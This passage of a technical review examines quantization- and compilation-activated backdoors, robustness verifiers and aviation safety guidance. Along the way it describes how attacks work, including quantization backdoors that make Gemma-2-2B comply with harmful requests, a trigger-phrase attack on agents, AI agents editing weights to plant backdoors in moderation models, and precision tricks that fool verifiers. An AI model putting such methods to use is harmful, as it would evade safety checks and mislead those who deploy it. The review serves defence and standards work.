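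QuantGuard's 63.0% comes from a single case, an attack that makes Gemma-2-2B comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate was below 4% in all other cases. QVec removed the interval attacks reliably but damaged the models most, as one would expect if it reverses nearly a quarter of the roundings without checking the effect. It hardly affected the real outlier attack, although its own paper reports good results against outliers.

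ReQOR performed best overall, although its developers ran the comparison and there seem to be no independent tests. It increases the quantized models' average memory use from 2.81 GiB to 2.90 GiB when it restores 32 directions, and to 4.90 GiB when it restores all observed directions. Restoring every possible direction would reproduce the source model's calculations and undo much of the benefit of quantizing.

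ReQOR assumes that the source model is harmless, so it would preserve an ordinary backdoor. It also assumes that harmless prompts reveal the relevant errors. Seo and colleagues say they did not test attackers who keep those errors small on harmless inputs. The attacks they tested affect the model without a trigger, which makes the errors easier to see. Most attacks on image classifiers use a visual trigger, and Liu and Yan's attack on agents uses a trigger phrase. Fifty prompts without that phrase might reveal much less of the relevant error.

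### Does quantization remove ordinary backdoors?

Some defenders use quantization itself as a treatment for ordinary backdoors, in the hope that rounding will destroy the attacker's changes. It sometimes does, as in Hong and colleagues' 4-bit ResNet18. But in *Quantization Blindspots*, 4-bit quantization of the CIFAR-10 network lowered clean accuracy by 38 points and attack success by only 9, to 91.0%. The traffic-sign network kept both its accuracy and its backdoor. (The benchmark's 8-bit results are weaker evidence that backdoors survive, if it quantized only the last layer.)

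Dabholkar and colleagues tested the idea on vision-language models in November 2026. They had used the AI agents Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to edit the models' weights without training. A faint pattern in an image then made a content-moderation model rate harmful pictures as safe, and made a text-reading model output "1337". The team quantized each edited model to 4 and 8 bits and tested it on 50 samples. They measured damage by how often its answers on clean inputs matched those of the unedited model at the same precision.

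The backdoor that Opus put in ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model, still succeeded every time at both precisions, and the model agreed with the unedited version on at least 98% of clean inputs. In PaliGemma, a text-reading model, the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but agreement on clean inputs fell to 39%. QwenGuard, another moderation model, produced malformed output on nearly all clean inputs at 8 bits, whichever agent had edited it.

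Two of the paper's results show that quantization can remove a backdoor with little or moderate damage to the model, although the paper concludes that it either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. At 4 bits, QwenGuard as edited by Opus lost its backdoor and still agreed with the unedited model on 98% of clean inputs. At 8 bits, the backdoor that Mythos put in ShieldGemma succeeded only 3% of the time, with 89% agreement. The outcome varied with the model, the agent and the format. A user who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't tell whether quantization has removed it, even if they can see whether the model still works.

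Surprisingly, 8-bit quantization did more damage than 4-bit in several of these models, probably because the agents' edits included some very large weights. The 8-bit format in the software they used gives each row of weights a single scale, so one large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole row. The 4-bit formats have a separate scale for each small block of weights, which limits the damage to that block. If this explanation is right, the number of bits is a poor guide to whether quantization will remove a backdoor, and users would have to test the exact format they plan to ship.

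## What a proof about the source model says about the shipped model

Tests, searches and scans can miss faults, whereas a robustness certificate rules them out for every input within a stated distance of a given image. But most certificates apply to an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, and no device runs such a network. To certify the shipped model, a tester must either prove a limit on how far it can differ from the source model or verify the shipped model directly.

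### Sound and complete verifiers

A *verifier* is a program that tries to produce a robustness certificate for a given network, input and distance. For a classifier with one score *f*ⱼ per class and an image *x*\* with the label *y*, it has to prove that

$$f_y(x) - f_j(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ and every other class } j$$

The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if every claim for which it returns "true" holds, and *complete* if it returns "true" for every claim that holds. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. An adversarial search that returns "true" whenever it finds no bad input is complete but not sound, because it may have missed one.

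Many sound verifiers start with the range of values that each pixel can take and compute a range for every neuron, layer by layer, rounding the ends outwards. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, the network is robust for all inputs in those pixel ranges. The computed ranges are usually wider than they need to be, so these verifiers often return "unknown" for a robust network.

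### A network that changes with the precision

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network, which uses exact real numbers, from the deployed network that particular hardware and software compute. They prove that a verifier can be sound for the theoretical network and still be wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks that exploit the difference, using a neuron that calculates

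$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

The exact answer is 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. In 32-bit floating point the sum comes out as 0, because that format cannot store every whole number above 2²⁴ (16,777,216). The next number it can store is 16,777,218, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216. The neuron's output therefore depends on the precision, and the attacker connects the neuron to the rest of the network so that one of the two results changes the predictions.

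The team added this neuron to a small MNIST classifier. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse. Changing the precision alone switches the behaviour, so the input needs no trigger.

Eight verifiers, in ten configurations, were run on the first 100 test images. Each verifier received the version of the network that misbehaves at the precision the verifier was not using. All ten configurations certified at least some of the images, although the network gets almost every image wrong at the other precision.

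In nine of the configurations, the verifier ran in 64-bit arithmetic and the network misbehaved only in 32-bit arithmetic. The certificates were therefore correct for the theoretical network but not for the deployed one, and the failure was not a programming error. The tenth looks worse, because the verifier used 32-bit arithmetic and the network misbehaved when the sum was 1, which is also its value in exact arithmetic. That verifier apparently certified a network whose theoretical version misbehaves too.

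The order of addition also affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries choose the order for speed, and their choice can depend on the hardware and on how many images the user processes at once. One of the team's networks, run with PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten. Another network behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried, but some orders of addition would make it misbehave, and no verifier detected this.

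A verifier can allow for these effects if it follows the device's exact precision and order of operations. Szász and colleagues expect that practical verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind, such as that the device always adds in the same order. They do not offer such a verifier.

These attacks exploit floating-point precision and summation order, not integer quantization. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total doesn't overflow. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to verify deployed networks soundly. But converting a network to 8-bit integers changes its weights far more than moving from 64-bit to 32-bit floating point does, so a certificate for the source model is even weaker evidence about an 8-bit shipped model, unless someone bounds the effect of the conversion.

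### Does this happen without an attacker?

A weight of 16 million is easy to spot, and ordinary networks don't contain one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) checked whether ordinary networks also receive false certificates. The certifier it tested is unusually trustworthy because it does its own calculations exactly and has been formally proved correct, but it assumes that the network calculates exactly too.

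Murray searched for false certificates on three ordinary 32-bit networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For every certified test image, Murray looked for another image within the usual distance that the network classified differently, and found none. False certificates did exist at distances of around a millionth, which are far too small to matter.

Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave fewer digits for the original values, which made the rounding errors in the output about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network classified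 differently. The same change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. There may be more, because the search can miss some.

Rounding error in an unmanipulated 32-bit floating-point network is small enough to ignore in practice, but a certifier that ignores it cannot distinguish that network from a manipulated one. With 8-bit integers, the error is too large to ignore even in an unmanipulated network. Rane's 8-bit ResNet50 gave different answers from the full-precision version on about 4% of ordinary images.

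### Backdoors that compilation activates

Before a network runs on a device, a compiler often rewrites its calculations to make them faster. It might replace (0.1*x* + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1*x* + 0.2, which is mathematically equal but can round differently. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested three unmodified compilers on 100 random images per network. The outputs changed by less than 0.000001, and no predicted label changed.

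A backdoor can exploit the tiny numerical changes that compilation introduces. The attacker splits the network at an early layer and designs a small patch that pushes some neurons in that layer to higher values than ordinary images do. The attacker then sets a threshold between the value the patch produces before compilation and the slightly different value it produces afterwards. If these values are 5.000000 and 5.000001, the neuron outputs zero before compilation and a tiny positive number after it. Finally, the attacker trains the later layers to predict the target class whenever that output is positive.

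The tests covered six image classifiers, each with three compilers and on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the patch had almost no effect. After compilation, it succeeded on 96.6% to 100% of images, while the compiled and uncompiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images. The attacker can also target a single build. A backdoor designed for PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card worked 99.8% of the time on that build, but only at chance level on the other five combinations of compiler and processor. A company that tests only its desktop build could therefore miss a backdoor in the build it ships.

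Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers in 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, none of which was known to have been tampered with. They searched for images on which a model's two highest scores nearly tied and checked whether compilation changed the answer. When it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values for as long as compilation still changed the answer at least 80% of the time. They found such "natural triggers" in 31 of the models.

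These triggers are much less useful to an attacker than a planted backdoor. In one example, the team could randomise 25,373 pixels. If the image had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the trigger filled the other half. The search also doesn't let an attacker choose the class the model outputs. The finding shows that honest compilation can change a model's answers, much as the searches for disagreement inputs showed for honest quantization, but not that 31 popular models contain a practical backdoor.

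### When a certificate carries over

A certificate for the source model does extend to the shipped model if quantization changes the scores by less than the certificate has to spare. Let *f* be the source model and *g* the shipped model. Suppose that for every input in a region, the source model's score for the correct class is at least *m* higher than any other score, and that no score differs between the two models by more than *e*. In the worst case, quantization lowers the correct score by *e* and raises a rival's score by *e*:

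$$g_y(x) - g_j(x) \ge \left(f_y(x) - e\right) - \left(f_j(x) + e\right) \ge m - 2e$$

The shipped model is therefore certain to give the same answer throughout the region if *m* is greater than 2*e*.

Suppose the source model's margin *m* is 0.30 and quantization changes each score by at most *e*. If *e* is 0.10, the shipped model's margin is at least 0.10, so the certificate still holds. If *e* is 0.16, the lower bound on the margin is −0.02, so the certificate no longer guarantees the shipped model's answer. Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 in the source model could become 0.44 and 0.46 in the shipped one, which would change the answer. But both scores could instead rise by 0.16, which would leave the margin at 0.30. A verifier that bounds the change in the margin directly can therefore sometimes prove more than one that bounds each score separately.

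An ordinary certificate establishes only that the margin stays above zero, but for this calculation the tester needs to know how far above. One way to find out is to measure the margin at the image and subtract the most it could fall within the certified region. If the margin is 0.50 at the image and can fall by at most 0.20 within the region, then *m* is 0.30.

Murray uses the same reasoning to repair floating-point certificates. The repaired certifier adds enough to the required margin to cover the worst rounding error anywhere in the region. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates, except on CIFAR-10. It applies to floating-point networks but not integer ones.

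The tester also cannot estimate *e* by trying a sample of inputs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, compilation changed the scores by less than a millionth on random images but changed the answer on nearly every image with the attacker's patch. The bound on *e* has to hold for every input in the region, so it needs a separate proof.

### Bounding the difference between the two models

The simplest way to bound *e* is with a formula. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) derives one that multiplies the rounding error in each layer by the most that the other layers could amplify it, then adds up the results. Suppose a network has three layers, each neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1, and rounding changes each weight by 0.0005. Each layer can then amplify its input by a factor of 10, and rounding can shift a layer's output by 0.05 for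 inputs of up to 1. The bound on *e* comes to about 3 × 10 × 10 × 0.05, or 15, which is too large to be useful when the margin is 0.30. It is this large because the formula assumes that every error is as large as possible and that all the errors push in the same direction through every layer.

Computing the range of possible outputs for each model and subtracting one range from the other also gives too loose a bound on their difference. If the source model's score can be anywhere from 2 to 5 and the shipped model's from 2.1 to 5.1, subtraction allows a difference of up to 3.1, even if the two scores never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input.

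*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) avoids this by tracking the difference between the two models layer by layer. The difference at each layer comes from the difference in the previous layer's output, the rounding of the layer's weights and biases, and the rounding of its own output. Suppose a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4, its input in the source model lies between 0 and 1, and the two models' inputs differ by at most 0.02. The incoming difference contributes up to 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 in either direction, and rounding the weight contributes between −0.037 and 0. If the device rounds the result to steps of 0.01, that contributes up to 0.005 in either direction. The total difference lies between −0.050 and 0.013, and the program passes this range on to the next layer.

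If the resulting bound is too loose, QEBVerif moves to a slower method. It writes both networks as a set of linear equations and inequalities, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and asks a standard solver for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than the permitted amount. If no solution exists, the bound holds. With unlimited time this method always settles the question, at least in theory. (The solver itself calculates in floating point, and some of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable to an earlier attack that exploits a solver's numerical errors.)

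Zhang and colleagues tested QEBVerif on handwritten digits and on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The networks had between 310 and 4,890 neurons, and the shipped versions used 4 to 10 bits. Following the differences alone settled 60.19% of the tasks, and the full method settled 88.59% within an hour per task. The full method did not run on the largest digit network, and the next largest has about 1,800 neurons. By comparison, the version of ResNet18 that researchers usually train on CIFAR-10 produces 65,536 values in its first layer.

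The fast method also proves fewer tasks and takes longer as networks grow. With 8-bit versions of the digit networks, it proved 136 of 150 tasks for the smallest network, in just over a second each, but only 27 of 150 for the largest, in about four and a half minutes each.

These success rates are also for an easier problem than carrying over a certificate. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues bound only the change in the predicted class's score. If that score changes by 0.01 while another class's score rises by 0.50, their bound holds but the predicted class may change. The *m* − 2*e* rule requires a bound on the change in every class's score. Their general definition allows for this, but their classifier experiments don't report it.

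*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) presents a newer method that bounds every output. The method describes each neuron's possible values with a *zonotope*, a centre plus a sum of error terms that different neurons can share. If two neurons both equal 5 plus the same error term, their difference is exactly zero, but keeping a separate range for each neuron would lose that connection. A slower variant adds constraints that remove some impossible combinations of values.

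The comparison between the method and QEBVerif's fast stage used ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, with a single starting input. The table gives the average width of the range that contains the difference between the two models' outputs, so smaller is better.

| Largest change to each input | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, fast stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
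| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19/256 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Constrained zonotopes give better bounds for small input regions, and QEBVerif does for large ones. Plain zonotopes give looser bounds but take only about 2 milliseconds, nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif. All three bounds become very large when the inputs can vary by a tenth of their range, even though these networks have only six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

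Little of that growth comes from quantization. With a change of 19/256, the zonotope bounds were nearly identical at 6, 8 and 10 bits, although rounding to 10 bits is 16 times finer than rounding to 6. A likely reason is that Debbas and colleagues bound the two models separately and then subtract, so most of the width comes from uncertainty about each model's own output. Such a loose bound can't show that a certificate for the source model also holds for the shipped model, but it isn't evidence that the shipped model is unsafe.

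### Verifying the quantized model directly

A tester can also verify the shipped model directly instead of comparing it with the source model. The certificate then applies to the network that runs on the device, and the tester doesn't lose 2*e* of margin. This also works when the source model isn't available. Integer arithmetic removes the problem of summation order.

According to Zhang and colleagues, early direct verifiers translated an integer network into a logic problem about strings of bits, and later ones that used integer programming were faster. They built a similar verifier and ran it on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, using 30 images and three distances. The 8-bit version stayed robust as the distance grew, while the 4-bit version became less robust. The 4-bit version also differed more from the source model.

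The main obstacle to direct verification is again size, as Debbas and colleagues say the exact methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. A company also has to repeat the whole proof for every version it ships. If it carries over a certificate from the source model instead, it can compute *m* once and only has to bound *e* for each version. For one product with one chip, direct verification seems the better choice wherever it is feasible.

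The verifier also has to model the conversion correctly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) includes the device's arithmetic in the verification problem, and notes that post-training quantization usually does more than round the weights, for example by rescaling them first. QEBVerif assumes scales that are powers of two, but common converters fit the scale to the weights. A tester would therefore have to adapt QEBVerif before applying it to a TensorFlow Lite file.

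The most direct approach is to verify the program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) converts networks to plain C code and applies general software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic exactly. This works in principle, but the tools cannot yet handle the scale of the problem, and half of those tested gave a noticeable number of wrong verdicts. Tool developers have since used the paper's benchmark to remove most or all of these errors from the leading tools. A tester who relies on a certificate should still check the verifier on networks with known faults.

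### A patch can lie outside the certified region

Even a correct certificate for the shipped model covers only the neighbourhoods of the images the tester chose. If the certified distance is at least 8 out of 255 per pixel, the certificate would rule out an attack like DIVA, which changes each pixel by at most that much, but not a backdoor triggered by a visible patch.

On the black background of an MNIST digit, Ma and colleagues' 6 × 6 white square changes 36 pixels from 0 to 1. The usual straight-line distance between the clean and the altered image is

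$$\sqrt{36 \times 1^2} = 6$$

Murray's certificates for MNIST cover a distance of 0.3, and the altered image is 20 times as far away. The altered image is also out of range if the certificate limits each pixel separately, because a grey pixel with a value of 100 has to rise by 155 to become white, far more than a limit of 8. A shipped model could have a valid certificate for every clean test image and still contain a backdoor that works on almost every image with the square.

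Extending the certified distance to 6 would not help. That distance allows 36 pixels to change completely, which is enough to redraw a 3 as an 8, and a good classifier should then change its output. The claim would therefore be false even for a network that nobody had tampered with.

A better region for this purpose keeps most of the image fixed and lets the pixels inside one 6 × 6 square take any value. A certificate for that region would rule out every 6 × 6 trigger in that position on that image. The square has 27 × 27 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image, so the tester would need 729 proofs per image. Each proof would be hard, because the bounds above were already very loose when the inputs varied by a tenth of their range, and here 36 pixels vary over their full range. The experiments with QEBVerif and zonotopes didn't include regions of this kind.

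Comparing the two models over such a region would be a direct test for a quantization-conditioned backdoor. The source model still gives the right answer when the patch is present, often by a wide margin. If the shipped model gives a different answer on the same image, at least one score must differ between the models by at least half that margin. No sound method could then prove that *e* is small enough for the certificate to carry over. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger's pattern, but the region has to be large enough to contain the trigger.

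## What safety guidance asks of the trained model and the shipped model

Verifiers cannot yet prove what quantization does to a full-sized vision network, so regulators have to decide what other evidence to accept. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is advance guidance, not law, and lists objectives that a company should meet to get a system approved. It distinguishes the *trained model*, which comes out of training, from the *inference model*, which is adapted to the target platform. These correspond to the source model and the shipped model.

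The guidance builds on joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when a model moves from the development environment to the operational one. The projects produced a "W-shaped" process, in which engineers train and verify a model, then implement it and verify it again.

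### Objectives before and after conversion

The objectives most relevant to quantization are these (LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation):

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any optimisation after training that may affect behaviour, such as pruning or quantization, and assess its impact |
| LM-13 | Verify the source model's robustness in adverse conditions |
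| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the conversion, including how far the two models' outputs may differ |
| IMP-04 | Identify every transformation, with its tools and hardware, and validate its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the model properties the company has defined |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the shipped model |
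| IMP-08 | Measure the shipped model's performance on the test dataset |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify the shipped model's stability under small input changes and its robustness in adverse conditions |
| IMP-11 | Test the shipped model against its requirements, on the target platform and with the sensors |

A company that followed all of these could not test only the source model. But the concept paper treats quantization in two ways that are hard to reconcile. LM-06 names it as an optimisation that may change behaviour, so the company has to address it before it finishes verifying the trained model. A later passage allows optimisations during implementation, including the "choice of the arithmetic (e.g. fixed point format)", as long as they don't affect behaviour or performance. Fixed-point formats store fractions as scaled integers, so a company could argue that this passage covers 8-bit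 quantization.

The first reading is safer. Quantizing Rane's ResNet50 to 8 bits changed about 4% of its answers, so it is hard to say that quantization had no effect on behaviour. If the company quantizes the network before the main verification, most of the evidence will apply to the quantized network.

### Which evidence carries over

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) states that engineers in conventional avionics verify requirements on the target system unless they can justify relying on tests from another environment. The authors work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

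EASA's guidance is similar. The company has to repeat the accuracy, stability and robustness tests on the shipped model. It can reuse its evidence about the datasets and the training process, such as whether retraining on slightly different data produces a similar network. If it verifies all the model's properties on the target platform, it can skip IMP-07's analysis of platform differences.

EASA asks for *generalisation bounds*, which estimate how much worse a model will do on new data than on the data used to develop it. The company checks these bounds on the source model under LM-14, but no implementation objective requires it to repeat the check on the shipped model. The bounds apply to the shipped model only if the company shows under IMP-06 that the conversion preserved the relevant properties.

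The rules for moving an approved model to a new chip may have a gap. The company has to repeat the implementation objectives, but EASA expects no change to the training objectives, including LM-06. If the new chip needs a different quantization format, the old assessment would no longer describe the shipped model. The company should find this problem when it validates every transformation, as IMP-04 still requires, but it could miss it if it used the table of exemptions as a checklist.

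### Exact and approximate preservation

The aviation industry is writing a more detailed standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the standard's main objective for implementation is *semantics preservation*: the trained model should keep its meaning on the final hardware. Valot and colleagues consider what that could mean in practice.

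The strictest version is *bit-accurate replication*, in which the two models give identical outputs. Besides the network's formulas, engineers must specify the number formats, what happens on overflow (in signed 8-bit arithmetic, 127 + 1 doesn't fit), the order of every addition, the approximations used for functions such as exponentials, and how the processor rounds intermediate results. ONNX, the exchange format the team used, leaves some of these details unspecified.

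A quantized network cannot be a bit-accurate copy of its full-precision source, except by coincidence. Even without quantization, the team's 32-bit networks gave outputs on an embedded processor that differed from those in the training framework by up to 0.0000007. Exact replication is more realistic if the reference network is already quantized. Engineers could verify an integer network in simulation and then require the device to produce the same integers, although Nagel and colleagues' warning about operations that are hard to simulate would still apply.

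The alternative is to allow a limited change. Let *f* be the source model, *g* the shipped model, *R* the largest acceptable error and *b* a reserve kept for the conversion. The engineers look for a limit ε such that

$$E_{\text{source}} \le R - b \;\text{ and }\; \max_x |f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; E_{\text{shipped}} \le R$$

where *E* is the model's error against the true answers. One of the team's networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error on the test data was 0.55, and the designers allowed 1.0, so on this measure the conversion could change each output by about 0.45. Other measures leave less room. The designers also required the network to explain at least 83% of the variation in the true values, and the source model explained 84.1%. This reduced the permitted change to 0.008.

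The table shows the largest change in output for this network and for one that estimates the loads on an aircraft.

| Number format | Weight estimator, limit 0.008 | Load estimator, limit 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
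| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

(The load estimator's 14-bit result is odd, because 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015. The published figure may have been rounded down.)

Quantization can therefore meet the approximate standard, but perhaps not at 8 bits, the precision most vision products use. The team didn't test that precision, but at 10 bits the changes were already about four and seven times the limits. Steps at 8 bits are four times coarser, so both networks would very probably fail without further training. A classifier might tolerate larger changes, since its answer switches only when one score overtakes another. The integer versions ran on an ordinary server, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave on an aircraft's processor.

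For classifiers, the team's method explicitly allows some answers to change. The engineers assume that every score can shift by ε in the worst direction, count how many test images the network would still get right, and choose the largest ε that keeps accuracy above the requirement. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gets 98.65% of the 12,630 GTSRB test images right and the requirement is 97%. About 208 correct answers could then become wrong without accuracy falling below 97%.

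The method can also compare object detectors. It lets each corner of the predicted box move by up to ε and calculates the worst overlap with the true box, as a share of the area the two boxes cover together. If the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and the source model predicts a box of 95 × 95 from the same corner, the overlap is 90%. With an ε of 5 pixels, it could fall to 81%, which would still count as a correct detection under the common 50% threshold.

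Valot and colleagues' limit resembles the bound *e* that a certificate needs to carry over to the shipped model, but they measured it on 4,288 test inputs and did not prove it for all inputs. If quantization never changed the weight estimator's output by more than 0.008, it could not activate a harmful backdoor. But an attacker could look for an input that breaks the limit. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work could prove the limit or bound the probability of exceeding it, but only a proof would help against an attacker.

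### Would comparing average accuracy be enough?

An accuracy comparison would satisfy IMP-08, which calls for the shipped model's performance on the test dataset and an explanation of any divergence. Ma and colleagues' backdoored ResNet50 for traffic signs would pass this comparison because its accuracy rose slightly after conversion. Valot and colleagues warn that relying on the test set "might not be sufficient nor appropriate" for verifying an implementation.

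IMP-06 could be much stricter than IMP-08, depending on which properties the company chooses to preserve. If the company chooses overall accuracy, IMP-06 adds little to IMP-08. If it requires the same answer on every test image, Rane's ResNet50 would fail. EASA gives "using the same test data set and obtaining the same results" as one way to show preservation, which could mean either the same score or the same individual answers.

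Comparing the two models' answers on each test image would reveal ordinary inputs on which they disagree, but it would miss a backdoor if no test image contained the trigger. EASA expects that companies will need specific methods, such as formal verification, for IMP-06, but current verifiers can't rule out a patch trigger in a network of a useful size.

### Safety objectives and security objectives

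The conversion objectives mainly concern safety. They cover errors from faults, noisy sensors, bad weather and unfamiliar conditions, and tests on representative data suit those causes well. EASA has three separate security objectives for errors that somebody may be trying to cause. The company should identify threats (IS-01), document how it will deal with them (IS-02), and verify that its measures work (IS-03).

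**A backdoored source model** would probably pass the safety tests, for the reasons above. The risk is greater with an open-source or commercial model, because EASA lets the company rely on the supplier's documentation for several training objectives, including the assessment of quantization in LM-06. If the supplier is the attacker, that documentation can't be trusted. The company still has to test the shipped model, but the tests need not include any input that resembles a trigger.

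IS-01 covers this attack. Under IS-01, companies should consider *poisoning*, which the concept paper defines to include altering the model itself to insert a backdoor. As an example of verification for IS-03, EASA suggests applying the STRIP detector before the model enters service, but does not specify which version to scan. The version matters because STRIP worked only after quantization in Ma and colleagues' tests. STRIP also checks individual inputs, so the tester may have no triggered image to give it before release. It may be more useful as a monitor on the device.

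**A tampered quantizer** is harder to place in the guidance. IMP-04 asks the company to identify the conversion tools, which creates a record that an investigator could use to repeat the conversion. But it doesn't ask for a second conversion with an independent tool, and QuRA's 4-bit classifiers had almost normal accuracy. Valot and colleagues argue that engineers cannot assume a converted model is equivalent to the original unless the converter is qualified or has enough service experience, or somebody reviews both models. (Qualification means formal evidence that a tool does its job correctly.)

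EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on unchecked output in a safety-related activity. The same reasoning would suit quantizers, whether or not they count as AI-based. Measuring accuracy should not count as full verification, since the QuRA attack is designed to preserve accuracy. Qualification also has limits, because it gives evidence about only one version of a tool, which an attacker could later replace.

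IS-01 suggests considering the threats of poisoning, adversarial inputs and attempts to extract information by querying the model. It doesn't list a corrupted converter. EASA's wider discussion warns that design and production processes can be a source of security risk, and a careful company would include the converter under that warning, but the text doesn't prompt it to.

The clearest gap is in testing for **disagreement inputs**. LM-13 calls for testing the source model with adversarial inputs, but an image made with DIVA would not reveal a problem there, because DIVA is designed to make images that the source model classifies correctly. IMP-10 calls for robustness tests on the shipped model, but it suggests testing only unusual conditions and unfamiliar data, and doesn't mention adversarial inputs. The concept paper's definition of robustness does include them, so a strict reader would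 test for them anyway.

The security objectives cover such attacks under the name *evasion*. EASA's example is an image projected onto a runway that makes a landing system warn of an object. For verification, however, IS-03 refers the company back to LM-13, so a company could follow both sets of suggestions and never search for adversarial inputs on the network installed on the aircraft. LM-13 also suggests retraining on the adversarial inputs the company finds. This might help indirectly, since adversarial training made DIVA much less successful in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

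EASA acknowledges that no protection measure has proved effective in every case, and that a machine-learning system's defences may weaken faster than those of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks. An independent sensor or a pilot who can override the network may protect against all three attacks, even if nobody detects them.

### Road vehicles

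Carmakers follow different standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctioning electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but perform too poorly to be safe. Cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so the automotive standards separate safety from security even more sharply than EASA's concept paper does.

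ISO 26262 already contains ideas that apply to quantization. It recommends *back-to-back testing*, in which engineers run the same tests on a model and on the code generated from it. If they don't test on the target hardware, they have to analyse how the test environment differs from it. For software tools, they consider whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product and how likely they are to notice it.

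These measures would help with accidental bugs in a converter. They are weaker against the three attacks, for much the same reasons as in aviation. A tampered quantizer also makes tool assessment less reliable, because engineers may rate an error as easy to notice when the attacker has designed it to escape their usual tests.

### The aviation rules are still drafts

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, a set of detailed specifications, on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems, and was open for comment until 12 August.

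EUROCAE, the European standards body developing ED-324/ARP6983 with SAE International, at one point listed a target date of 31 December 2025. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft, and a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. It is unclear whether they met it. According to Valot and colleagues, the draft and EASA's guidance both cover only systems whose failure would be classed in aviation as "minor" or "major", not the more severe "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

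The joint group is preparing a separate report on information security, which EUROCAE lists as a draft due on 31 December 2026, so there is still time to close some of the gaps. The changes need not be large. The guidance could require adversarial tests and backdoor scans on the inference model as well as the trained one, and ask companies to repeat the conversion with an independently obtained tool. Backdoors would still be difficult to rule out with these checks in place.
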